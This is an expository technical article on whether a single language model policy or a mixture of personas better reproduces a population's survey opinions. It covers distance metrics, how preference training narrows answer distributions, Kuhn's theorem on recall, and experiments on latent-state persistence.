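# Matching a population's opinions with one language model policy or a mixture of personas

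## What it means to match a population's opinions

For any prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the software running it draws one at random. If researchers ask a model the same opinion question a thousand times, its answers can vary, much as a thousand people's would. Researchers can try to match that variation to a real population's in two broad ways. They can train or prompt one model until it gives each answer as often as the population does. Or they can first draw an imagined respondent, such as a retired farmer or a young renter, and have the model answer as that person.

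Suppose a city surveys its residents about a ban on private fireworks, and 62% support it. One system sends the bare question to a model that answers "support" with probability 0.62. Another system picks a homeowner with probability 0.6 or a renter with probability 0.4, and instructs the model to answer as that person. Its simulated homeowners support the ban 80% of the time and its renters 35% of the time, so overall support is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.62. Nobody could tell from the tally on this question which system produced it. The systems may give different results when someone asks the same simulated respondent a second question, or wants the answers of renters alone.

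The most practical reason for wanting either system is to simulate a population. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) describes how social scientists use language models to stand in for people when they pilot a questionnaire or model a society. A simulated public is of little use for these tasks if everyone in it holds the majority view.

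The other reason concerns assistants that talk to the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 tended to voice only the dominant view of certain groups. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model to choose between "a good democracy" and "a strong economy". The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

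Matching is not always the right goal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that if half the public believes a misconception, nobody wants an assistant to assert it in half of its replies. A system that reproduces opinions in proportion to how common they are will also reproduce the harmful ones. The case for matching is strongest where there is no correct answer, or where the purpose is to study the population.

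### The basic terms

A policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. In the fireworks example, the system that sends only the question is a single policy, and the one that first picks a homeowner or a renter is a persona mixture. A persona can be a written description, a group label or a separately trained component, as long as it makes the model answer as a particular kind of person.

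The target distribution is the set of answer shares that the system should reproduce, here 62% and 38%. It usually comes from a survey, and pollsters weight respondents to correct for over- or under-represented groups. It is therefore an estimate, and its error can be large for small subgroups.

The shares of people who give each answer to one question form a marginal distribution. A joint distribution gives the share who hold each combination of answers across several questions. If 62% of residents support the fireworks ban and 50% support a night curfew for bars, the share who support both could be anything from 12% to 50%. A system can therefore get every marginal right and still produce respondents whose views no real person would combine.

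Calibration here means that the system gives each answer as often as the population does. Machine-learning papers more often use the word for confidence, where a model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. That definition presupposes a right answer. A model could be 99% confident, and correct, that most residents support the ban, but to be calibrated in the sense used here, it would still have to answer "oppose" 38% of the time.

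Steerability is how faithfully the output moves when the request changes to another group, stance or population. The output has to move by the right amount as well as in the right direction. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, and it chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, that figure rose to 73.9%. About 31% of Russians give that answer, so the model moved in the right direction but much too far.

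Good calibration does not guarantee good steering either. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical case with two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50–50 split exactly, but it is wrong about both groups.

### Getting a distribution out of a model

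Researchers can measure a model's answer shares in three ways, and the choice affects the result. One is to read the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words). Santurkar and colleagues show the model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and record the probability of each letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens, measure refusals separately and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This method takes little compute because a single pass yields the whole distribution, but not every commercial service exposes the probabilities.

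Repeated sampling means running the prompt many times and counting the answers. If the reply is one letter and the software draws from the unmodified probabilities, each answer's share approaches its token probability as the runs accumulate. It may not if the model writes some reasoning first, or if the operator changes the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. Sampling also adds noise. With 100 runs and a true share of 62%, the standard error is about five percentage points. Meister and colleagues use a variant in which the model writes a string of 30 answers in one reply. Even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, measured by total variation, which is explained below.

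The remaining method is to have the model state the distribution in one reply, for example that 62% would support the ban and 38% would oppose it. Such a reply contains no simulated respondents, so anyone who wants them must draw them from these percentages with an ordinary random number generator.

The methods often give different results. Meister and colleagues told a model the bias of a coin and had it simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the bias it was given. When the model instead wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages, the results were much closer. On opinion questions too, models tend to describe a group's answers more accurately than they sample them.

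The methods can also disagree about which answer is most likely. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B to predict national groups' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running cross-national study. On 37% of the questions, averaged over the three models, the most likely answer in the distribution a model described was not the one with the highest token probability. A score from one method is therefore weak evidence about the others.

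### Measuring the gap

Total variation distance is the simplest way to compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, respondents choose three options in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The absolute differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.1. This small distance suggests a good match even though the model never gives an answer that one in ten respondents chose.

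In the benchmark of Meister and colleagues, which averages over several surveys and groups, lower scores mean a closer match. Giving every option equal probability scored 0.363. Always giving the group's most common answer did much worse, scoring about 0.71, even though it requires knowing the majority view perfectly.

Jensen–Shannon distance is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, which is infinite if $Q$ gives zero probability to an answer that occurs in $P$. The distance avoids this by taking the KL divergence of $P$ and of $Q$ from their average, then the square root of the mean of the two divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is easily confused with the distance, omits the square root.

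Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the answers. Suppose every respondent says "a great deal". A model that always says "a fair amount" and a model that always says "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the respondents. Santurkar and colleagues consider this misleading, because "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal". They number the options in order and measure how much probability has to move, and by how many steps, to turn one distribution into the other. Dividing by the largest possible distance puts the result between 0 and 1.

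Values on different scales are not comparable. For the three-option example, total variation is 0.10, Jensen–Shannon distance (with base-2 logarithms) is about 0.24, and normalized Wasserstein distance is 0.05 if the options are ordered.

Many of the target distributions in this field come from two datasets. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 questions, with answer shares for the United States as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues, gives answer shares by country for 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. These country shares can test marginals, but testing whether simulated respondents combine their opinions as real ones do requires individual survey records.

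### Three kinds of pluralism

Much of the work on these designs is called pluralistic alignment, and its usual terms come from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each response as that population is, which is calibration in the sense above. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a given attribute or perspective when asked to. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable answers in its response. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

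A single policy is meant to achieve distributional pluralism directly, while a persona mixture relies on steerable pluralism to achieve it, because the accuracy of the mixture's combined answers depends on each persona's answers and the probability of drawing that persona. Overton pluralism differs from both. A reply that lays out the arguments for and against the fireworks ban can be Overton-pluralistic without conveying that 62% of residents support it. Sorensen and colleagues note that the Overton and distributional goals may conflict within one model.

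### How preference training changes a policy

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further, which makes it a post-trained model. The part of that training that matters most for opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied to GPT-3. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Developers first train the model on examples of good replies. They then collect human judgments about which of two replies is better and fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Finally, they adjust the policy to earn a high score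 without straying too far from the policy it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The exact solution to this problem is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the human judges split 62–38 between "support" and "oppose", each preferring the answer they agree with, and the starting policy gives both answers equal probability. The fitted scores $r$ then differ by $\ln(0.62/0.38)\approx 0.49$. With $\beta=1$, the trained policy answers "support" 62% of the time, which matches the population exactly. With $\beta=0.1$, it does so 99.3% of the time. The objective rewards the better-liked answer, so the policy reproduces the population's shares only if $\beta$ and the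 starting policy happen to have the right values.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. They rearrange the exact solution so that the policy's own probabilities express the reward. Each reply $y$ then has an implied score $s(y)$: divide the probability that the policy gives the reply by the probability that the starting policy gave it, take the logarithm, and multiply by $\beta$. Training works directly on pairs of a preferred reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$, and minimizes

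$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_c)-s(y_r)\big).$$

DPO widens the preferred reply's advantage over the rejected one, relative to the starting policy. Its ideal solution is the same as RLHF's, so the 62–38 calculation also applies to DPO. By 2026, preference training was one of several training stages, which also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Early measurements are consistent with the worry that post-training narrows a model's answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of several models on GlobalOpinionQA. After post-training, the Jensen–Shannon distance to American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. These models are small by current standards, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from the rest of post-training. There was one exception on a personality questionnaire,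 where OpenAI's post-trained GPT-3.5 Turbo came closer to human answers than davinci-002, though they could not confirm that davinci-002 was a true base model.

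## When one policy and a mixture of personas are equivalent

Given a question $x$, a persona mixture draws a persona $z$ with probability $w(z)$, the mixture weight, and then an answer $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x,z)$. Anyone who receives only the answers observes an average over the personas:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z w(z)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

The persona is a latent variable because it influences the answer without appearing in it. In *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) build a simulator on this identity. It draws a persona description, then an example of a real person's writing, and puts both into the prompt of an unmodified model. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the same identity to real populations, writing a population's preference between two replies as the sum of its subgroups' preferences, each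 weighted by the subgroup's share.

The sum on the right gives each answer a probability, and a single policy can assign those same probabilities. The two designs are therefore equivalent on one isolated question. Collecting more answers doesn't help tell them apart, because replies from the policy and replies from the mixture, with a new persona drawn for each, are all independent draws from the same distribution.

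The tally also can't show which personas a mixture contains. In the fireworks example, support rates of 0.9 among homeowners and 0.2 among renters would also produce 62%, as would a population in which 62% always say yes and 38% always say no.

Training on pooled data pushes a single model towards this average, even if nobody labels the groups. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each observed answer. Chakraborty and colleagues show that when several groups supply the data, the loss is lowest where the model's probabilities equal the weighted average of the groups' probabilities. They treat this as a defect, because a reward model fitted this way can misrepresent every group. Their lower bound on the misfit for a group is larger when the group is small or its preferences are distinctive. But the average is the right target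 for someone who only wants the population's answer shares. The average must be taken over probabilities, because averaging the logits or weights of separate persona models generally gives a different result.

### What a second question reveals

Suppose a city is considering a tram line and a cycle lane. A resident in group A, which makes up 60% of the city, supports each proposal with probability 0.9. A resident in group B, the other 40%, supports each with probability 0.2. Within each group, a resident's views on the two proposals are independent. Overall support for each proposal is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

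If a simulated respondent keeps the same persona for both questions, the share who support both is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.502. If the system draws each answer independently, the share is 0.62² ≈ 0.384.

| | Both | Tram only | Cycle lane only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona persists | 0.502 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.262 |
| Every answer drawn afresh | 0.384 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.144 |

Both rows give 62% support for each proposal, but the total variation distance between them is 0.235. The difference grows with longer questionnaires. With ten such proposals, 21% of respondents would support all ten if each kept the same persona throughout, compared with 0.8% if every answer were a new draw.

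A single policy that receives each question in a new conversation produces the lower row of the table, and so does a persona mixture that draws a new persona before each question. The mixture gets the joint distribution wrong even though its personas and weights are accurate.

A single policy can produce the upper row if its prompt for the cycle-lane question includes its answer about the tram. It has to support the tram with probability 0.62, and then support the cycle lane with probability 0.502/0.62 ≈ 0.81 if it supported the tram and 0.118/0.38 ≈ 0.31 if it opposed the tram. The share supporting both is then 0.502.

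These conditional probabilities are what Bayes' rule gives for a respondent whose group is unknown. Support for the tram raises the probability of group A from 0.6 to 0.54/0.62 = 0.87, and 0.87 × 0.9 + 0.13 × 0.2 = 0.81. If the answers are independent within each persona, as here, the general rule for the answer to question $t$ is

$$p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=\sum_z w(z\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\,p(y_t\mid z),$$

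where the weights now depend on the answers so far. After support for both proposals, the weight on group A is 0.97, and support for a third such proposal has probability 0.88. The policy doesn't have to represent groups or carry out this calculation, as long as its probabilities come out the same.

Memory of earlier answers can even reproduce correlations within a group that a fixed persona alone does not. Suppose instead that, in both groups, the residents who support the tram are exactly those who support the cycle lane. Support for each proposal is still 62%, but now 62% support both. A mixture that keeps the group label and asks each question in a separate conversation would still give a 0.502 probability of supporting both, because it treats answers within a group as independent. A single policy with its earlier answer in the prompt could give 0.62, as could a persona mixture that keeps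 both the transcript and the label. The designs therefore differ in whether information persists between answers, and a persona is only one way to carry that information.

Persistence also restricts the weights. In a survey where everyone answers every question, the weights have to be the same for every question, or one persona could not last for the whole questionnaire. Bui and colleagues let their weights depend on the prompt, because critics review art-house films more often than casual viewers do. That makes sense for reviews, since reviewers choose what to review.

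### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists studied the same problem in the 1950s. A player in a game with several moves can randomize in two ways. A player with a mixed strategy picks a complete plan at random before the game begins, with a choice for every situation that might arise, and then follows it. A player with a behavior strategy makes a separate random choice at each decision point. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that, in a finite game, a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with an equivalent behavior strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every final outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

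Perfect recall means that at each move the player remembers everything they knew at earlier moves and every choice they made. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger break this into three independent requirements: players never forget what they did, never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them.

In a survey, a complete plan is a filled-in questionnaire. In an interview with follow-up questions, it is an answer to every question that could come up, after every possible conversation up to that point. Drawing a persona and then that persona's answers amounts to drawing a complete plan at random. A single policy that randomly chooses its answer at each question corresponds to a behavior strategy, and it has perfect recall if its prompt always contains the full transcript. The interviewer is the other player, and since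 the equivalence holds against any opponent, it also holds when the interviewer chooses each question based on the previous answers.

A counterexample in the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows why recall is necessary. One player makes two choices and, at the later one, doesn't know what they chose earlier. The survey equivalent is a population in which half the people support both the tram and the cycle lane and half oppose both. A policy without memory supports the tram with probability $p$ and the cycle lane with probability $q$. To avoid ever supporting only the tram, it needs $p(1-q)=0$, so either $p=0$ or $q=1$. If $p=0$, nobody supports both, and if $q=1$, nobody opposes both, so no choice of $p$ and $q$ matches the population.

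Kuhn also proved the converse, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy. Most textbooks leave this out, as Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*. The converse means a system that discards part of the transcript can't match every population, however well its developers train it.

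Converting a single policy into a mixture requires weaker conditions than the reverse. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that a mixed strategy can reproduce any behavior strategy, even without perfect recall, as long as no course of play passes through the same decision point twice. A persona mixture can therefore match any single policy, though its "personas" may only be complete answer sheets.

Kuhn's proof covers finite games, including a questionnaire with a limited number of questions and a fixed list of options. If respondents could answer with any point on a continuous scale, the result would need the extension in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021), which proves both directions of the theorem for continuous choices.

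### How real models use their memory

The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but training may not find it. The game of 20 questions gives some idea of what language models do. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a user asking a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but according to the paper, the chatbot generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without first picking an object. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits, and it may name another if the user regenerates the reply. A behavior strategy with recall works the same way, and an opponent who plays the game once can't distinguish it from a player with a fixed object, provided the probabilities are right.

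In practice, one policy and a mixture of personas often aren't equivalent. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. They asked each question in a separate conversation and ran 200 trials for each number. If a model had picked a number and answered honestly, its ten "yes" rates would sum to 1. For eleven of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, the sum was below 0.05 because they almost always answered "no". For an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the sum was close to 1 (1.085), and most of its "yes" answers were for the number 7.

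The failure shows directly that the models' answer probabilities don't match those of any player who has picked a number. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the models hold no hidden number. That may be true, but a model with no hidden number could pass this test by answering "yes" to a tenth of these questions.

Their longer experiment tests consistency. Each model was supposed to have one of 60 objects in mind, and answered up to 250 questions about whether it was heavier, longer or harder than another object. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every trial, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o answered all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5% of trials. That rose to 21% when the researchers told it at every step which object it had, and to 27.5% when they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects. GPT-4o therefore contradicted itself in most trials even when the latent variable,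 the object, was explicit and persistent. These models date from 2024, and few surveys have 250 questions that constrain each other so tightly, so the result is better evidence of the kind of error to expect than of its size today.

Shanahan and colleagues mention that an easy remedy is to let the chatbot record its object in a monologue hidden from the user. This would also work for opinions, and it makes the two designs harder to tell apart. A model that begins its hidden reasoning by describing a 58-year-old farmer and then answers as that farmer has sampled a persona. The mixture weights are then the model's probabilities of writing each description, rather than figures from a census.

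### When errors in the personas cancel

The equivalence so far assumes accurate personas. Suppose instead that persona $z$ answers with distribution $q_z$, while the real group's distribution is $p_z$. If the weights are correct, the error of the whole mixture is at most the weighted average of the personas' errors:

$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\sum_z w(z)\,p_z,\ \sum_z w(z)\,q_z\Big)\ \le\ \sum_z w(z)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_z,q_z).$$

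This follows from applying the triangle inequality to each answer. The absolute value of a weighted sum of errors is never larger than the weighted sum of their absolute values, so accurate personas with correct weights guarantee an accurate total.

The total can be accurate even when the personas are not, because errors in opposite directions cancel, as in Wu and Bodhwani's case of two swapped groups. Suppose the simulated members of group A always support the tram and those of group B never do. The simulation is then off by 0.10 for group A and 0.20 for group B, so the bound is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14. Total simulated support is 0.60, only 0.02 from the true figure. If both errors had been upward, with group A at 1.0 and group B at 0.4, the total would have been 0.76 and the error the full 0.14.

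The errors no longer cancel when the groups are compared. The true gap in support between A and B is 0.70, but the caricatures produce a gap of 1.00. The overestimate of 0.10 for A and the underestimate of 0.20 for B nearly offset each other in the total, but they add up to 0.30 in the difference. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, notes that a comparison between groups depends on both the size and the direction of each group's error.

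Survey experiments, which test whether a change of wording or information shifts opinion, have a similar weakness. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) points out that even if the simulated average is within some tolerance of the human average in each of the two conditions, the estimated effect can be wrong by as much as the sum of the two tolerances. With a tolerance of five percentage points in each condition, the simulation could show no effect when the real effect is ten points.

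Caricatured personas also match joint distributions poorly. If each simulated respondent keeps the same caricatured persona for both questions, 60% of respondents support both proposals, 40% support neither, and nobody is split. The total variation distance from the true joint distribution is 0.236, almost the same as for a system that draws every answer afresh. But fresh draws remove the association between the two answers, while caricatures exaggerate it. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews literature reporting that simulated publics have trouble matching the correlations between real survey items.

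### The effect of wrong weights

Accurate personas still give a wrong overall result if the system draws them in the wrong proportions. A simulation that draws groups A and B equally often would put support for the tram at 0.55 instead of 0.62. The error is the mistake in the weight times the gap between the groups, here 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07. It is therefore zero on questions where the groups agree and largest where they differ most. With more than two groups, the error is at most the total variation distance between the wrong and right weights times the largest distance between any two groups' answers. In the worst case, inaccurate personas add their weighted average error to this.

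Researchers can easily introduce such an error by simulating the same number of people for every combination of attributes. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) describes a study in which language models filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, for personas on a balanced grid of this kind. Half of the simulations behind every figure for a racial or income group came from transgender personas, although transgender people are under 1% of adults. The pooled scores were 1.2 to 1.8 points higher than those for cisgender personas alone. The study therefore used only the cisgender personas for its main comparison with the real population. The problem didn't affect contrasts between groups on the grid.

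This kind of error is simple to correct when the true shares are known, because the personas can stay the same. Researchers can reweight a mixture to match a different population in the same way, but a single policy has no separate weights to adjust.

### Variation between and within groups

A simulated population can vary because its personas differ from each other, or because one persona gives different answers on different draws. Count support for the tram as $Y=1$ and opposition as $Y=0$. The variance of the answers then splits into two parts:

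$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid z)]}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid z])}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

In the city, the part within groups is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.118. The part between groups is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.62)² + 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.62)², which is also 0.118 to three decimals. They add up to 0.236, or 0.62 × 0.38.

The variance between groups explains the gap in the two-question example. The covariance between two answers splits in the same way, into the average covariance within groups and the covariance between the groups' averages. Answers within a group are independent here, so the first part is zero and the second is 0.502 − 0.384 = 0.118. This equals the variance between groups because each group supports both proposals at the same rate. Drawing a new persona for every question leaves the variance of each answer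 unchanged but reduces the covariance to zero.

For the caricatured personas, the variance is 0 within groups and 0.24 between them, so the total is almost exactly right even though the split is completely wrong. On a yes-or-no question, checking the total variance adds nothing to checking the average, because an average of $m$ always gives a variance of $m(1-m)$. More generally, *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* notes that the mean and total variance together do not determine how much of the variation comes from differences between personas and how much from repeated draws.

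For questions with more than two options, the variance can be replaced with the probability that two independent draws give different answers, $1-\sum_y p(y)^2$. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), which concerns models that grade other systems' output, uses this quantity to separate variation between prompts from variation between repeated calls. For a mixture of personas, it equals the average probability that two draws from the same persona differ, plus the average squared distance between each persona's distribution and the overall one.

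Researchers have to ask the same persona the same question many times to measure the split. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), each simulated respondent was a prompt with four attributes. A panel of 500 respondents contained between 57 and 120 distinct prompts, and repeated draws from one prompt nearly always gave the same answer. Almost all the variation in such a panel is between prompts, as it is with the caricatures.

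Whether that is an error depends on what the persona stands for. Splitting groups A and B each into residents who support the tram and residents who oppose it would leave the total variance at 0.236, but all of it would lie between groups. A persona detailed enough to describe one person with a settled opinion should give the same answer every time, but a persona with four attributes stands for many people who disagree with each other, so its answers should vary as theirs do.

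## The case for one policy trained to match the population

The most direct way to make a model support the fireworks ban in 62% of its answers is to train one model to match that figure. The developer then doesn't need a list of groups. Splitting residents into homeowners and renters, or by age or party, is a modelling choice, and people within each group will still disagree. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that methods for handling divergent preferences generally assume known or clearly labelled groups, but real group identities are often unobservable.

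Surveys also measure the overall share more precisely than subgroup shares. In a random sample of 1,000 residents, the standard error of the 62% is about 1.5 percentage points. For a subgroup of 50 respondents, it would be nearly seven points, and a persona for that subgroup has to match the less precise figure.

A single policy is also easier to audit. An auditor asks it a survey question many times and compares the share of each answer with the survey results. A mixture of twenty personas needs twenty such tests and a check of the weights, because the personas' errors can cancel out and leave the total correct. A developer can also set a single policy's target without a survey, such as a 50–50 split on some dispute, and doesn't have to work out which personas would produce it.

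These advantages depend on training that actually reaches the target, and ordinary preference training aims at something else.

### Why preference training overshoots

For a single prompt, the objective that RLHF and DPO share is to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

Papers use $\beta$ in two opposite ways. In the RLHF and DPO formulas above, it multiplies the penalty. Here, as in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), it divides the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and stronger pressure from the reward.

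The exact solution stated earlier follows in a few steps. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y)=\log\pi_\beta(y)-\beta r(y)+\log Z$. Substituting this into the KL term cancels the expected reward and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big).$$

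$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The unique best policy is therefore $\pi_\beta$, or

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\exp(\beta r(y)).$$

Training multiplies the base policy's odds between two answers by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their rewards. If the base policy gives them even odds, a gap of 1 at $\beta=5$ produces odds of $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means that 73% of the judges prefer the answer with the higher reward, but the trained policy picks that answer over the other 99.3% of the time.

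When the base odds are even and a share $p$ of the judges prefer the first answer, the trained policy gives that answer with probability $p^\beta/(p^\beta+(1-p)^\beta)$. Only $\beta=1$ returns the judges' own split:

| Judges' split | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=10$ | $\beta=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 62–38 | 62% | 92% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 73–27 | 73% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

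The last column is not far-fetched. Dierking and colleagues used $\beta=100$ in their own reinforcement learning runs.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that an algorithm that loses diversity and ends up with one answer has solved its training problem correctly. The gradient of the regularized objective is exactly the gradient of a KL divergence to $\pi_\beta$, so training already matches the policy to a distribution, but one that usually has a single peak. They also show that weak penalties tend to give single-peaked targets in both directions of the KL divergence. The common explanation for the loss of diversity, that minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ favours one peak while minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ covers them all, therefore doesn't carry over to regularized reinforcement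 learning.

If two answers have the same reward, the formula leaves their relative odds where the base policy had them, whatever the value of $\beta$, so equal rewards do not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the base policy rarely gives, until the formula assigns every good answer the same probability. A uniform spread is useful for generating varied molecules but is not what a survey requires. The same algebra can produce any target distribution $q$, because the optimal policy is exactly $q$ when the reward is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$.

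Papers disagree about whether to call the optimum collapse, though mostly because they use the word differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer with a positive probability under the base policy keeps one after training. An answer that falls from 27% to 0.7% of replies has not disappeared, but a simulated public that gives it so rarely is useless for studying the people who hold that view. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximizing expected reward itself creates the pressure toward collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers must tune it carefully.

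### Changing the penalty

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model virtually ignores minority preferences. If training includes no penalty, a 51–49 split among the judges is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time.

They also show that setting $\beta=1$ still leaves the trained policy biased toward the base policy's leanings, even with a perfect reward model. Suppose the judges split 62–38 for the ban, but the base policy supports it only 30% of the time. The trained policy's odds of supporting the ban are then (0.30/0.70) × (0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.70, which means 41% support. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove this bias. Stopping training early can reduce it, but the objective still has the wrong optimum.

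The bias can be large for long replies. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B and compared their probabilities, one reply usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. They suspect this is because the replies differed in length, since a text's probability shrinks with every additional token. One-letter survey answers would not have this particular problem.

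Their solution is to look for a different penalty. They add a term $R(\pi(y))$ to the reward and ask which functions $R$ make the best policy equal to the reward model's preferences, $\pi^*(y)=e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}$. At the maximum, every answer must satisfy

$$r(y)+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)+\lambda=0,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the probabilities summing to one. If $\pi$ is the desired policy, then $r(y)=\log\pi+c$ for some constant $c$. Since $R+\pi R'$ is the derivative of $\pi R$, the condition says that this derivative equals $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. Integrating gives

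$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

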